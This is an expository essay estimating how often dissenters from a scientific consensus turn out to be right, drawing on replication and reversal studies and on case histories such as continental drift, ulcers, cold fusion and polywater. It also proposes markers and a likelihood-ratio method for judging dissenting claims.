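He could think of three. Under Stalin the Soviet government promoted Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and geneticists lost their jobs or went to prison. Freud's psychoanalysis dominated psychiatry from about 1930 to 1980. Behaviourism, in the strong form that Alexander believes was common in the 1950s, taught that thoughts and emotions did not exist. He then supposed that there were about fifty fields of similar importance, and that each had room for about five such theories in a century:

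3 failures ÷ (50 fields × 5 theories) = 3/250 = 1.2%

Alexander strongly suspected three more failures that scientists had not yet admitted, which brought the figure to 6/250, or 2.4%. If he had spotted only half of the unadmitted failures, the total would be nine, or 3.6%.

The 250 is a guess, and other guesses are just as reasonable. With 30 fields and three theories in each, nine failures would be 10% of the total. With 100 fields and ten theories in each, they would be 0.9%. The total depends on what one counts as a field and as a fundamental theory.

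The three failures are also the ones Alexander happened to think of. A commenter pointed out that two came from the field he knew best, and that the third was famous because a hostile government was responsible for it. A geologist or a chemist might well have listed three different ones. Alexander thought that psychology is much less exact than climatology and should be expected to produce more errors, which would make his figure too high for climate science. The two biases work in opposite directions, and it is hard to say which is larger.

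The third condition excludes too many cases. American geologists' rejection of continental drift happened after 1900, concerned the central theory of their field, and was certainly wrong. The case doesn't qualify, though, because Wegener's supporters were mostly scientists. Adding it would raise the unadjusted figure only from 1.2% to 1.6%, but if the rule leaves out the best-known vindication of the century, it probably leaves out others. Alexander remarked in the comments that educated amateurs, the dissenters he was counting, prove right against a whole field much more rarely than one camp of experts does against another.

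Any such estimate also depends on whose opinion counts as the consensus. Slate Star Codex's *Contrarians, Crackpots, and Consensus* describes a pyramid with specialist researchers at the top, followed by other researchers in the field, the people who write guidelines and textbooks, doctors and journalists, and finally the public. The journalist Gary Taubes, for example, attacked official advice on diet. Some specialists seem to have already accepted his better points, which were new to most doctors. His main theory, that low-carbohydrate diets would solve the obesity epidemic, has not held up well. Taubes might count as partly vindicated if the consensus is what doctors believed, but if it is what specialists believed, he was right only where he agreed with it.

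Alexander made the same mistake about himself. In 2009 he thought he had noticed, almost alone, that many published results could not be repeated. He later learned of a poll by *Nature* in which 90% of scientists called this a crisis and 3% said there was none. A tally of his own successful dissents would have included this one, although there was no consensus against him.

Even if the 3.6% figure were exactly right, it would measure how often a consensus is false, not how often a dissenter is right. Alexander compared it with the roughly 3% of climate papers that reject human-caused warming, and remarked that it was not much more encouraging for sceptics. But the two numbers are similar only by coincidence, because the 3% is the size of the minority, not its chance of being right.

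### The thirty-eight climate papers

A more direct way to measure dissenters' success is to collect their papers and check them. Rasmus Benestad, a Norwegian climate scientist, and six colleagues repeated the analyses in 38 papers that disputed the consensus on climate change. They published their computer code so that others could check the work. One of the colleagues, Nuccitelli, writes in *Here's what happens when you try to replicate climate contrarian papers* that they wanted to find out whether the small minority of dissenting papers might be right.

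Quartz's *There is still scientific research that says man-made climate change is a myth* reports that all 38 papers had flaws, many of them serious. With the flaws corrected, the papers would probably have supported the consensus or been inconclusive. The most common problem was leaving out evidence that didn't fit, and ScienceAlert also lists unsuitable statistics and faulty physics.

Benestad writes in *Let's learn from mistakes* (2015) that his team chose the most visible contrarian papers and that it would be wrong to treat them as a random sample, so this result should not be read as a success rate of zero. The World Economic Forum's *The 3% of scientific papers that deny climate change?* (2017) comes close to that reading when it describes the project as an attempt to replicate "those 3% of papers". An early version of the study, Benestad's *Agnotology* (2013), notes that people had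 cited all of its examples in public arguments about the causes of climate change. Papers become famous in such arguments because they are useful to one side, and they may be better or worse than contrarian papers that nobody quotes.

Even if the sample had been random, finding no sound paper among 38 would not have shown that none existed. If a share *p* of all contrarian papers were sound, the chance of drawing 38 unsound ones would be (1 − *p*)³⁸. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 7.6%, so the result would have been compatible with a success rate of up to 7% or 8%.

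The bigger weakness is that Benestad's team did not examine any mainstream papers in the same way. A determined critic with the data could find some flaw in most scientific papers. If half of mainstream climate papers also had serious flaws, the finding would be much less damaging to the contrarians than if only a twentieth did. Benestad replies that checking mainstream papers would not have explained why the contrarians got different answers. That is a fair defence of his aim, but without the comparison his results can't show how much worse the contrarian papers were.

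Five journals rejected the study before a sixth published it. One hostile referee, Ross McKitrick, had his own work among the 38 papers it examined. Another, the economist Richard Tol, said that 38 papers were too many to replicate and too few to reveal any pattern, and that many of the criticisms did not bear on the papers' main findings. His last point matters most for a count, because a paper with a mistake can still have a true conclusion. The study is good evidence that the best-known scientific arguments against the climate consensus were weak, but it gives no reliable rate at which dissent proves right, even in climate science.

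### How often accepted findings fail

Researchers have found much higher failure rates in medicine, where they can test an accepted belief by running a trial. *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) reviewed every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 that tested an established medical practice. In 146 of these (40%), the practice was no better than doing less or than what doctors had done before. Another 138 (38%) supported the practice, and the rest were inconclusive.

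The 40% figure can't be applied to everything doctors do, because the 363 practices were more doubtful than average from the start. Trials are expensive, and researchers rarely run one on a treatment that nobody doubts, such as setting a broken leg. Many of the 363 practices may never have had the support of nearly all specialists.

The reversal rate also depends heavily on the denominator. In 2019 Diana Herrera-Perez, Prasad and others published a larger survey, which identified 396 reversals among more than 3,000 randomized trials in three leading journals, or about 13%. This is lower than the earlier 40% almost entirely because the total includes trials of new treatments, which could not count as reversals whatever the result. Prasad's earlier survey included 1,344 articles on medical practices, new or old, and dividing its 146 reversals by that number gives 11%, close to the 2019 figure.

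In 2005, John Ioannidis counted how often later research contradicted influential clinical studies. He took 49 studies with more than 1,000 citations each and looked for later, better studies of the same questions. Forty-five of the 49 had claimed that a treatment worked. Later studies contradicted seven of these (16%), found a smaller benefit in another seven, and confirmed 20. Nobody had properly retested the other 11. Without those, the share contradicted rises to 21% (7 of 34). Studies that had not assigned patients to treatments at random held up much less well than the others. Later work contradicted or weakened five of the six, including reports that hormone therapy protected women from heart disease.

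Laboratory findings have been replicated even less often. *Clinical EFT as an evidence-based practice*, a review mainly about an alternative therapy, reports that the biotechnology company Amgen tried to repeat 53 landmark studies it hoped to use in developing cancer drugs and succeeded with only six, a failure rate of 89%. The review also reports that 270 researchers repeated 100 psychology studies and confirmed fewer than half.

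Such numbers measure how often famous studies fail to replicate, not how often a consensus is wrong, though people who oppose a consensus often quote them. The 47 cancer studies that Amgen could not repeat were single results, many of which specialists may have regarded as only promising. A consensus normally rests on many results and can remain sound when some of them fail. The medical reversals come closer to measuring how often a consensus is false, because doctors were using the treatments.

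In *The Pessimistic Induction* (2013), the philosopher Moti Mizrahi instead examined a random sample of 40 scientific theories from reference works. He found that scientists still accepted about 72% of them and had abandoned about 15%. He sampled at random because philosophers who argue that most past theories turned out to be false, and that present ones probably are too, usually rely on a handful of famous examples, which he considered hand-picked. With only 40 theories, the true share of abandoned ones could be anywhere from about 7% to 29%. It could also be higher, because reference works tend to omit forgotten theories and the newer theories in the sample have had less time to fail.

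None of these studies measured how often dissenters are right. A trial that shows a treatment is useless vindicates anyone who had publicly said so, but it doesn't vindicate people who had said a particular alternative was better, and there may have been dozens of them.

### Why rival dissenters lower one another's chances

Suppose that the probability that a consensus is wrong is *w*, and that dissenters have proposed *K* alternatives to it. Suppose also that the alternatives are incompatible with the consensus and with one another, so that at most one of them can be true. Since none can be true unless the consensus is wrong, their probabilities cannot add up to more than *w*:

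P(first alternative) + P(second) + … + P(*K*th) ≤ *w*

Dividing both sides by *K* gives the limit on their average:

average probability of an alternative ≤ *w*/*K*

If *w* is 3.6%, Alexander's highest figure, and there are 20 rival theories, their average chance of being right is at most 3.6% ÷ 20 = 0.18%, or about 1 in 550. The 3.6% comes from a guess, and the 20 is invented for illustration. The average is below this maximum if the truth might be something nobody has yet proposed.

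The limit applies only to the average. One of the 20 theories might have good evidence and a probability of 2.65%, while the other 19 have 0.05% each, which still totals 3.6%. If new evidence then shows that the consensus is probably wrong, *w* rises, and a single well-supported rival may account for nearly all of it. That is roughly what happened with continental drift in the 1960s.

The limit also doesn't apply to someone who says only that the consensus is false. Alexander points out that dismissing psychoanalysis as bunk was a perfectly good alternative to it. A critic who did that had the full probability *w* of being right. Simply denying the consensus is therefore more likely to be right than proposing a new theory, but less useful to a field that needs an explanation.

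Some alternatives can be true together. Bacteria and aspirin each cause some ulcers, so people who blamed either one were right. If up to *m* of the alternatives could be true at once, the limit becomes *m* × *w*/*K*. With five compatible theories among the 20, the average could be as high as 0.9%.

Referees sometimes reason this way without doing the calculation. Baruch Blumberg, one of Campanario's laureates, linked a protein in the blood to viral hepatitis. Referees at first rejected one of his team's papers because it proposed another "candidate virus" when there were already many. Most of the candidates did have to be wrong, which was a reason to be sceptical before reading the evidence, but Blumberg's evidence was good enough to win him a share of the 1976 Nobel Prize in medicine.

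### Directories of dissenters

Physics is the best place to look for an actual value of *K*, because dissenters there have compiled lists of themselves. Jean de Climont, in France, publishes a directory of people with an internet presence who object to some part of modern physics. *Reformist Physics* (2023), a post on a dissident's blog, reports that the 2023 edition has 9,671 names. In 2021, more than 2,500 of the people listed had their own theories, which de Climont called "all amazingly very different from one another". At one time he counted over 550 alternative theories.

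If all 550 theories were incompatible with one another, their average chance of being right could not exceed 1/550, or 0.18%, even if modern physics were certainly wrong. With *w* at 3.6%, the average chance would be below 0.007%. But very different theories can be compatible. A new account of gravity and a new account of the electron might both be true, so the real limit is higher by some unknown factor.

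The directory is not very reliable either. Borchardt (2018), who is listed in it, praises it warmly in *Review of de Climont's list of critics of regressive physics and cosmogony*, but he says that its descriptions of the theories leave much to be desired and asks for a way to correct them. He also concedes that opponents of the Big Bang, relativity and quantum mechanics are in "even more disarray" than the physicists they oppose. He has no reason to exaggerate this disarray, which is the condition under which the *w*/*K* limit is most restrictive.

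Other lists of physics dissenters are far shorter. The Natural Philosophy Alliance, many of whose members rejected Einstein's special theory of relativity, had a little over 80 members in 1995, according to The Scientist's *Letters*. For *Challenging dominant physics paradigms*, Campanario and the social scientist Brian Martin contacted dozens of well-qualified scientists who disputed established theories. If one person on each list were eventually vindicated, possibly the same person on all three, the rate would be about 0.01% for de Climont's directory, about 1.2% for the Alliance, and perhaps 2% or 3% for the well-qualified group. People probably disagree about how often dissenters succeed largely because some are thinking of the directory and others of the well-qualified scientists.

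Climate science has a list better suited to a proper count. *Skeptical Authors on Climate Science* identifies scientists by the public statements they signed, beginning with one from 1992 that had 46 signers and another from 1995 signed by 80 scientists and 25 weather forecasters. Signed statements have a date and a fixed text, so nobody can later add a scientist who turned out to be right or drop one who was forgotten. But the 46 signers of the 1992 statement endorsed the same text, so they will all be right or all be wrong about its claims, and in a success rate they are closer to one case than to 46.

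A researcher could do the same for older disputes by taking every paper in a field's journals from, say, 1950 that openly contradicted the consensus and finding out what became of each claim. This would still miss dissenters whose work the journals rejected, but it would include those who published and were forgotten.

Until someone does this, the best starting figure depends on what the dissenter is claiming. For a challenge to the central theory of an established science, Alexander's figure of a few per cent is the closest we have to an estimate of how often the consensus is wrong, and a dissenter with one theory among many should expect a much lower chance of being right. Someone who says that a common medical treatment doesn't work is more likely to be right, though 40% is almost certainly too high unless researchers already doubt the treatment enough to test it.

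| Estimate | Reference class | Rate | Main defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex, 2017 audit | First ten entries on Beaty's list of vindicated mavericks | 3 of 10 fitted the story | The list has no failures |
| Campanario | Nobel laureates who left accounts of resistance | None (19 and 24 laureates) | Everyone in the sample succeeded |
| Slate Star Codex, 2014 estimate | Fundamental theories in all major fields since 1900 | 1.2%, raised to 3.6% | Guessed total, and failures recalled from memory |
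| Benestad | 38 contrarian climate papers | All 38 had flaws | Chosen for visibility, with no mainstream papers for comparison |
| Prasad | 363 tests of established medical practices | 40% reversed | Researchers test the practices they doubt |
| Herrera-Perez | More than 3,000 trials in three journals | 13% were reversals | The total includes trials of new treatments |
| Ioannidis | 45 highly cited studies claiming that a treatment worked | 16% contradicted | Single studies, a quarter of them never retested |
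| Amgen | 53 landmark cancer studies | 89% not repeated | Single results, not consensuses |
| Mizrahi | 40 theories from reference works | About 15% abandoned | Small sample that omits forgotten theories |
| *w*/*K* illustration | 20 incompatible rivals to one consensus | At most 0.18% on average | Neither input is a measurement |

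## What separated the dissenters who were right

A base rate of a few per cent applies to a dissenter we know nothing else about. Usually we know more, such as how colleagues reacted or whether another laboratory got the same result. Such a feature is informative only if failed dissenters had it less often than vindicated ones. Popular accounts of mavericks rarely mention the failures, so they can't show which features matter.

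### Ridicule, rejected papers and persistence

Critics mocked Wegener and Marshall, but they also mocked Fleischmann and Pons, whose work, Hook recalls, they denounced as incompetence and delusion. Nobody has counted how often dissenters who were right were ridiculed compared with those who were wrong. Ridicule was plainly common in both groups, and wrong claims may well attract more of it.

A rejected paper doesn't help identify the dissenters who were right, because nearly every scientist has had work rejected. An Australian conference turned down Marshall's report, but *The Lancet* published his work. Dissenters who turned out to be wrong also published in leading journals, Duesberg in *Science* and Benveniste in *Nature*.

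Persistence does little to distinguish the dissenters who were right from those who were wrong. Wegener defended continental drift until his death in 1930, and Duesberg spent decades defending his claim that HIV does not cause AIDS. Almost everyone on a list of vindicated dissenters persisted, because people who drop an idea early seldom get the credit if it turns out to be right. The famous failures also persisted, because dissenters who withdrew their claims were mostly forgotten.

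### Confidence, eminence and outsiders

*Knowledge Overconfidence is Associated with Anti-Consensus Views on Controversial Scientific Issues* (Light, Fernbach and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies of people's attitudes to seven scientific issues and to COVID-19 vaccines and precautions. The strongest opponents of the consensus knew the least but thought they knew the most. The participants were members of the public, however, whereas a dissenting scientist like Duesberg knew a great deal about retroviruses. The result is a good reason to distrust a confident stranger on the subject of vaccines, but it doesn't show whether wrong specialists are more confident than right ones.

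Supporters of science can also be confident, as can dissenters who turn out to be right. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* (Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues, 2023) found that strong supporters and strong opponents of genetics in Britain both believed they understood it, but only the supporters actually did. Marshall was certain he was right about ulcers before he had a controlled trial.

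Eminence is harder to judge. Among all dissenters, including the thousands in de Climont's directory, a good scientific record probably raises the odds of being right, but nobody has measured by how much. Scientific American's *In Physics, Telling Cranks from Experts Ain't Easy* recalls that even the eminent astronomer Fred Hoyle thought flu viruses came from outer space. Luc Montagnier, who won a Nobel Prize for discovering HIV, later claimed that DNA solutions gave off electromagnetic signals after he had diluted them until no DNA should have remained. Because histories omit most of the obscure failures, the best-known cases give a misleading comparison, in which the failed dissenters were more eminent than the vindicated ones. Marshall was a trainee, while Duesberg belonged to the National Academy of Sciences.

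The term "outsider" covers people with very different backgrounds. Wegener was a meteorologist who had read the geological literature closely. Jim Carter, whom Scientific American also describes, owned a trailer park. He explained all of physics with "circlons", springs made of smaller springs, and tested the idea by blowing smoke rings from rubbish bins. A scientist from a neighbouring field may bring a useful method or have less to lose if the theory changes, but this is no reason to expect much from an amateur. Pauling's claims about vitamin C show that even a great scientist can go wrong outside his own field.

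### Sulloway's data on who supports new theories

The historian of science Frank Sulloway spent about 25 years collecting data on who supports new theories. His book *Born to Rebel* (1996) covers 3,890 participants in 28 scientific revolutions, according to Mendelsohn's *Abel Strikes Back*. Sulloway argues that firstborns begin with their parents' full attention and try to keep things as they are, while younger siblings have to find a new role and so become more rebellious. He found that laterborns were 4.6 times as likely as firstborns to support Darwin, and 3.6 times as likely to support Einstein's special theory of relativity. Times Higher Education's *Why your youngest are truly revolting* puts the figure for evolution at 9.7 times, perhaps because it covers a different part of the debate.

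These ratios describe who supports a new theory, not who is right. Laterborns were also more likely to support phrenology, which claimed to read character from the shape of the skull. In *Rebel with a Cause*, an interview in Skeptic, Sulloway says that filling universities with laterborns in 1799 would have been a mistake for this reason. Firstborns were 3.3 times as likely to support the germ theory of disease, which was right, but they also favoured eugenics and vitalism, the belief that living things contain a special force.

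The data themselves are in dispute. Sulloway explains the exceptions by sorting revolutions into types, calling relativity "technical" and germ theory conservative. Mendelsohn objects that relativity changed our understanding of space and time, and that Pasteur's conservatism doesn't make germ theory conservative. Sulloway's later paper, *Sources of Scientific Innovation* (2009), keeps such types and maintains that different kinds of people support each. That may be true, but being able to classify a revolution after seeing who supported it makes the theory harder to test.

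*Science, Sulloway, and Birth Order* (2016), an editorial in *Politics and the Life Sciences*, reports that an attempt to reproduce Sulloway's data on martyrs of the Reformation gave markedly different results. It did not recheck his data on scientists. The writer Judith Harris examined his claim that 196 properly controlled studies bore on birth order and personality, and found that he had counted each finding as a separate study. *How Does Birth Order and Number of Siblings Affect Fertility?* lists several later studies that found no link between birth order and personality or contradicted him, though comparisons of siblings within the same family have given different results. Sulloway concedes that more than half of over 2,000 birth-order studies found nothing significant, which he attributes to small samples and people's poor judgement of their own character.

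The dispute over Sulloway's figures hardly matters for judging a dissenter. Even if the figures are all correct, a rebellious temperament makes people more willing to accept new ideas, whether true or false.

### Effects that grow clearer with better measurement

*Pathological Science*, by the chemist Irving Langmuir (1953), describes discoveries that honest scientists had only imagined. For example, Bergen Davis and his colleague Barnes at Columbia University reported in 1929 that alpha particles captured electrons only when the electrons moved at certain exact speeds. A change of a hundredth of a volt supposedly cut the capture rate from 80% to nothing.

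Barnes measured the effect by counting faint flashes on a screen in a dark room. Langmuir visited and secretly had an assistant move the voltage by a tenth of a volt, but Barnes still counted a peak. At first Barnes could tell when the voltage was off because the assistant sat back in his chair. When the assistant pretended to keep adjusting the voltage, only about half of Barnes's twelve readings were right.

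The French physicist René Blondlot announced in 1903 that he had found "N-rays", which made dimly lit objects slightly easier to see. He passed the rays through an aluminium prism and measured their position to a tenth of a millimetre. The American physicist R. W. Wood pocketed the prism in the dark, and Blondlot kept getting the same measurements.

Langmuir thought such episodes had six symptoms in common:

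- A barely detectable cause produces the effect, and a stronger cause doesn't increase it. Ten bricks gave off no more N-rays than one.
- The effect stays near the limit of what anyone can detect, or appears only in the average of many measurements.
- Its discoverers claim great accuracy.
- They explain it with fantastic theories that contradict experience.
- They answer every criticism with an excuse made up on the spot.
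- Supporters grow to about half of those involved, then dwindle to almost none.

The last symptom is no use while a dispute is still going on, and plenty of geologists thought Wegener's theory fantastic. But the first two suggest a good marker if we reverse them. A real effect should become clearer as measurement improves. Random errors partly cancel in an average, so for a real effect:

clarity = (size of effect ÷ typical error) × √(number of measurements)

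If an effect is a fifth as large as the typical error of one measurement, it is as large as the typical error of the average after 25 measurements, twice as large after 100, and four times as large after 400. Taking more measurements makes a chance result fade but doesn't remove a bias. Barnes could have counted imaginary flashes for years and obtained a very steady average. Better measurement therefore has to include changes of method, such as using a new instrument or not telling observers which result to expect.

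A real effect tends to hold up or become clearer when the method improves. Benveniste's results with diluted antibody looked strong numerically but did not hold up when the method changed. Rousseau (1992), in *Case Studies in Pathological Science*, reports that repeated counts of the same sample agreed more closely than chance should allow, except when the counters did not know which sample they had. Warren's bacteria, in contrast, became much easier to see with a silver stain. This marker can still mislead, because a method that looks better may not be. Palmer's 1954 survey looked like a great improvement on earlier work, but it failed to find a bacterium that was really there.

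### Results that others can repeat

A result that other people can repeat is less likely to be one person's mistake, but a single repetition is weak evidence. In his talk Langmuir also described the Allison effect, a supposed method of identifying chemicals by timing how a magnetic field acted on light in a solution. Allison used it to announce new elements. In 1932 the chemist Wendell Latimer spent three weeks with Allison in Alabama, then built the apparatus in California. It worked so well that his colleague G. N. Lewis, who had bet him ten dollars that the effect wasn't real, paid up. Latimer published a paper saying that he had detected tritium, but he could never make the method work again and didn't know why.

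Allison reportedly identified twenty or thirty solutions that colleagues had labelled in secret. Langmuir could not explain this, but he had heard the story secondhand, so the test may have been less strict than it sounds. Still, the story is a reason to ask that several groups be able to repeat a result with their own equipment whenever a sceptic asks to see it. Marshall and Warren's bacterium met that standard within about two years, but cold fusion never did.

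### Confirmed risky predictions

A prediction is risky if it would probably fail were the consensus right. That probability determines how much a success is worth:

likelihood ratio = chance of the result if the dissenter is right ÷ chance of it if the consensus is right

If a result has a 90% chance under a dissenter's theory and a 15% chance under the consensus, observing it raises the odds of the dissenter's theory relative to the consensus sixfold. If it has a 90% chance under both, the odds don't change. The fossils shared by Africa and South America did little to support continental drift because the consensus could also account for them. The magnetic stripes on the sea floor were much stronger evidence.

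A scientist can avoid this risk by not running the test. Rousseau considers such avoidance the most important trait of pathological science. He says Fleischmann and Pons ran their cells only with heavy water, when ordinary water was the obvious comparison. Michael Salamon, a physicist at their own university, then spent more than five weeks in Pons's laboratory looking for radiation. He found none, whether or not the cells were producing heat. Pons replied that Salamon's team should perhaps have searched harder.

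### Support from unconnected specialists

Specialists who did not train or work with a dissenter have less personal reason to support the dissenter's claim. If they spend their own time testing it and still support it, they have probably found merit in it. Du Toit, for example, spent months doing fieldwork in South America.

Early enthusiasm for a dissenting claim is much weaker evidence that it is right than lasting support. Blondlot's N-rays attracted many papers, and at one time about half of them confirmed his results. Fleischmann and Pons had supporters on several continents within weeks of announcing cold fusion. The number of supporters who remain after a few years matters more, and so does whether they include people who began as opponents, as Blaser and Forman did with ulcers.

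### Conflict limited to one field

A claim is easier to believe if it requires only one group of specialists to be wrong. Marshall and Warren contradicted what gastroenterologists believed about acid, but microbiologists had no reason to object. Cold fusion required physicists to be wrong about how often nuclei fuse and also about what fusion produces. If each of two well-tested beliefs had a 5% chance of being false, and the two were independent, the chance that both were false would be:

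0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400

Real beliefs are rarely independent, so the penalty is usually smaller than this.

Hook adapts the idea of a "premature" claim from the biologist Gunther Stent. A claim is premature if no simple series of logical steps connects it to what a field already accepts. Hook thinks scientists are right to ignore or reject such claims until other kinds of evidence arrive. He advises people who make such claims to look for the missing connection.

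### Revision after failed tests

Someone who gives up part of a claim when a test fails is at least paying attention to the result, unlike someone who always finds a fault in the test. When Langmuir told Barnes that he wasn't measuring anything, Barnes answered at once that there was gas in the tube and that a change of temperature must have bent the plates out of line. Marshall did better. His experiment had given him only gastritis, so he made no claim about ulcers from it.

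This marker is probably the weakest of the six. Experiments sometimes go wrong, so some excuses are true. A dissenter responding to evidence can also give up the wrong part of a claim. Wegener made his theory worse this way when he dropped his early account of the Mid-Atlantic Ridge.

### Ehrlich's checklist

In *Nine Crazy Ideas in Science*, reviewed by Ingham (2002), the physicist Robert Ehrlich examines nine claims with a list of questions. He asks how many adjustable numbers a theory contains, since a theory with enough of them can fit any result. He also asks whether its supporters ignore unfavourable facts, whether they share their data and methods, and whether the idea breaks a basic principle such as the conservation of energy. These questions overlap with the markers for risky predictions, revision, repeatable results and limited conflict.

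Most of his questions can be answered on the day someone announces a claim. He doesn't ask whether an effect has grown clearer or who else has taken it up, which take years to find out. He gives more weight to the person, asking about political motives, attachment to the idea and honest use of statistics. These are worth knowing, but dissenters who turn out to be right can also be stubborn.

Ehrlich rates each idea from zero to four "cuckoos", where four means certainly false. He left out continental drift and cold fusion because they were already settled, and chose ideas he considered far from settled. One was the claim that HIV does not cause AIDS, which the evidence had refuted years earlier. Choosing open questions made the book livelier, but it meant he could not compare his ratings with known outcomes.

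### How the four main cases would have scored

The next table scores continental drift, ulcers, cold fusion and HIV denial using what scientists knew five and fifteen years after first publication. "Yes" counts as one point and "partly" as half. The scores are judgements, and a reader could reasonably move several by half a point.

| Marker | Drift (1917, 1927) | Ulcers (1988, 1998) | Cold fusion (1994, 2004) | HIV denial (1992, 2002) |
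|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others can repeat the observations | Yes, yes | Yes, yes | No, no | Partly, no |
| Clearer with better measurement | No, partly | Yes, yes | No, no | No, no |
| Confirmed risky predictions | No, partly | Partly, yes | No, no | No, no |
| Support from unconnected specialists | No, yes | Yes, yes | Partly, partly | No, no |
| Conflict limited to one field | Partly, partly | Yes, yes | No, no | No, no |
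| Revision after failed tests | Partly, no | Partly, yes | Partly, no | No, no |
| Total out of 6 | 2, 3½ | 5, 6 | 1, ½ | ½, 0 |

The ulcer case scores well from the start, although the first large trial of antibiotics, in 1988, gets only half a point because the patients could probably tell which treatment they were taking. Cold fusion gets half a point in 1994 because Fleischmann and Pons had abandoned their neutron measurements, and another half point in both years because a minority of researchers still reported heat. Duesberg gets half a point in 1992 because other scientists agreed that few blood cells were infected, but he loses it after the 1993 lymph node findings.

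Wegener's theory scores badly. In 1917 it had two points, only one more than cold fusion would have at the same age. Anyone could inspect the fossils and boulder beds he described, but few specialists had yet taken up the theory, perhaps partly because he had published his book in German during a world war. His prediction that Greenland was moving by metres a year had no support. By 1927 he had several allies, including du Toit, who had looked for more matching rocks and found them. But Jeffreys had shown three years earlier that the forces Wegener proposed were far too weak, and Wegener had not yet proposed others. The successful prediction about magnetic stripes came almost forty years later.

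A low score after five years is weak evidence against a claim, especially in a field where good tests take decades. The change in the score may be more useful, since the two vindicated claims gained points between the two dates and the two failed claims lost points.

### Quasicrystals and prions

The markers came partly from the four main cases, so they are likely to fit those cases. Other cases are a fairer test.

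In April 1982 the Israeli materials scientist Dan Shechtman fired electrons at a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese and saw a pattern of spots with tenfold symmetry. Crystallographers believed that the atoms in a crystal always repeat at regular intervals, which rules out that symmetry for the same reason that regular pentagons can't tile a floor. Each corner of a pentagon measures 108 degrees, and no whole number of them adds up to 360. The head of Shechtman's research group asked him to leave it, and Linus Pauling insisted for the rest of his life that the material was several ordinary crystals grown together.

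Shechtman and three colleagues published their discovery of quasicrystals in 1984. Other laboratories soon made similar materials, and two physicists had independently worked out how atoms could be ordered without forming a repeating pattern. By 1987 researchers had grown pieces large enough for X-ray measurements, which crystallographers trusted more than electron diffraction, and these showed the same symmetry. Quasicrystals would have scored at least five points within five years. Shechtman won the Nobel Prize in 2011.

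The prion theory did less well at first. In 1982 the American neurologist Stanley Prusiner argued that the infectious agent in scrapie, a brain disease of sheep, was a protein with no genes of its own. Biologists thought anything infectious needed DNA or RNA to multiply. He pointed out that treatments that damage protein made the agent less infectious, while treatments that destroy DNA and RNA did not. Then in 1985 researchers found that healthy animals make the same protein. Supporters proposed that the infectious form was folded differently and made normal copies refold to match.

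That explanation, which could have been an excuse, led to the risky prediction that animals unable to make the protein would be immune to scrapie. In 1993 a group in Zurich reported that mice without the gene for it did not get the disease. The prion hypothesis would have scored perhaps three points in 1987, mostly for purer samples and for the revision, and at least five by 1997, when Prusiner won his Nobel Prize. A few virologists still suspected a hidden virus.

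### Polywater and vitamin C

Polywater is the most troublesome case for the markers. In the 1960s the Soviet scientists Fedyakin and Derjaguin reported a new form of water that condensed in very thin glass tubes. According to Rousseau, who worked on it, it froze at about −50°C and boiled at about 300°C. American chemists found that it absorbed infrared light quite differently from ordinary water. In 1969 it would have met the markers of repeatable observations and support from unconnected specialists, because laboratories in several countries were making it and many theorists were proposing explanations for it.

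The researchers who made polywater were all repeating the same contamination. When Rousseau and a colleague pointed a laser at a sample, it turned to black char, which water can't do. Chemical analysis of later samples found up to 60% sodium. Supporters accepted that his samples were dirty but said that theirs weren't. He therefore made polywater from heavy water, which contains deuterium instead of ordinary hydrogen. Deuterium weighs twice as much, so its bond with oxygen should vibrate about 27% more slowly and absorb different infrared light. The spectrum did not change, suggesting that it came from something other than water. Rousseau then played handball, wrung the sweat from his shirt and found that the sweat's spectrum closely resembled polywater's.

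Other signs counted against polywater early on. If water could so easily turn into a more stable form, the oceans should have done so long ago, so the claim conflicted with thermodynamics as well as with chemists' beliefs about water. Analysts in Moscow found fatty substances in 25 of Derjaguin's samples, and he replied that only those 25 were contaminated.

Pauling's claim about vitamin C and cancer fails most but not all of these tests. In 1976 he and the Scottish surgeon Ewan Cameron reported that 100 dying cancer patients who took large doses had lived about four times as long as 1,000 similar patients from the same hospital's records. They had not assigned patients at random, so Cameron may have treated people who were likely to live longer anyway. Doctors at the Mayo Clinic then ran two randomized trials, published in 1979 and 1985, and found no benefit. Pauling objected that chemotherapy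 had weakened the patients in the first trial. The second trial avoided that problem, but he objected that the doctors had stopped the vitamin too soon.

Pauling was right that the treatments differed, since Cameron had started his patients on vitamin C injections and the Mayo doctors gave only pills. But Pauling had recommended pills to the public for years. His claim would get a point for limited conflict because it contradicted little besides medical opinion.

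Across all eight cases, the best sign that a dissenting claim was right was that the evidence for it grew clearer as measurement improved. By the fifteenth year, this was at least partly true of all four vindicated claims and of none of the failed ones. Repeatable observations and outside support were the next best signs, though polywater had both for a while. Limited conflict with accepted science was less reliable, since Pauling's claim had it and still failed, and the prion claim was vindicated despite contradicting a belief that most biologists shared.

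### Working out the odds

Suppose that a marker occurs in 60% of vindicated dissents and 10% of failed ones, for a likelihood ratio of 6. These percentages are invented. Starting from a base rate of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, independent markers of this strength give:

| Markers present | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None considered | 1/99 | 1% |
| One | 1/99 × 6 = 6/99 | about 6% |
| Two | 1/99 × 6 × 6 = 36/99 | about 27% |
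| Three | 1/99 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 216/99 | about 69% |

Dissenters are very rarely right, so a dissenter with only one good marker is still very probably wrong. With three, the claim is more likely true than false, even if no single result is decisive.

The calculation goes wrong if someone counts only the markers that are present. A missing marker is evidence too. In this example 40% of vindicated dissents and 90% of failed ones lack each marker, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of 40/90, or about 0.44. For a dissenter with three of the six markers and without the other three:

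1/99 × 6³ × 0.44³ ≈ 0.19, a probability of about 16%

Markers that tend to occur together are also weaker evidence than the table suggests. Specialists are more likely to support a result they can repeat, so repeatable results and outside support often appear in the same cases. In a hypothetical set of 100 vindicated dissents, 60 have repeatable results, 60 have outside support, and 54 have both. Among 1,000 failed dissents, 100 have each marker and 60 have both. Each marker alone is then six times as common among vindicated dissents as among failures (60% versus 10%). The two together are nine times as common (54% versus 6%), not 36 times as multiplying the two ratios would imply, and the probability that the dissent is right rises only to about 8%.

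Nobody knows the true ratios, and eight cases are too few to estimate them. Even a marker that occurs in all four vindicated cases and none of the four failures may be an imperfect guide. If 47% of all vindicated dissents had it, there would be about a 5% chance of finding it in all four, and if 53% of all failures had it, there would be about a 5% chance of finding it in none of the four. Both results together would be very unlikely, but eight cases can't distinguish a ratio of 3 from a ratio of 30.

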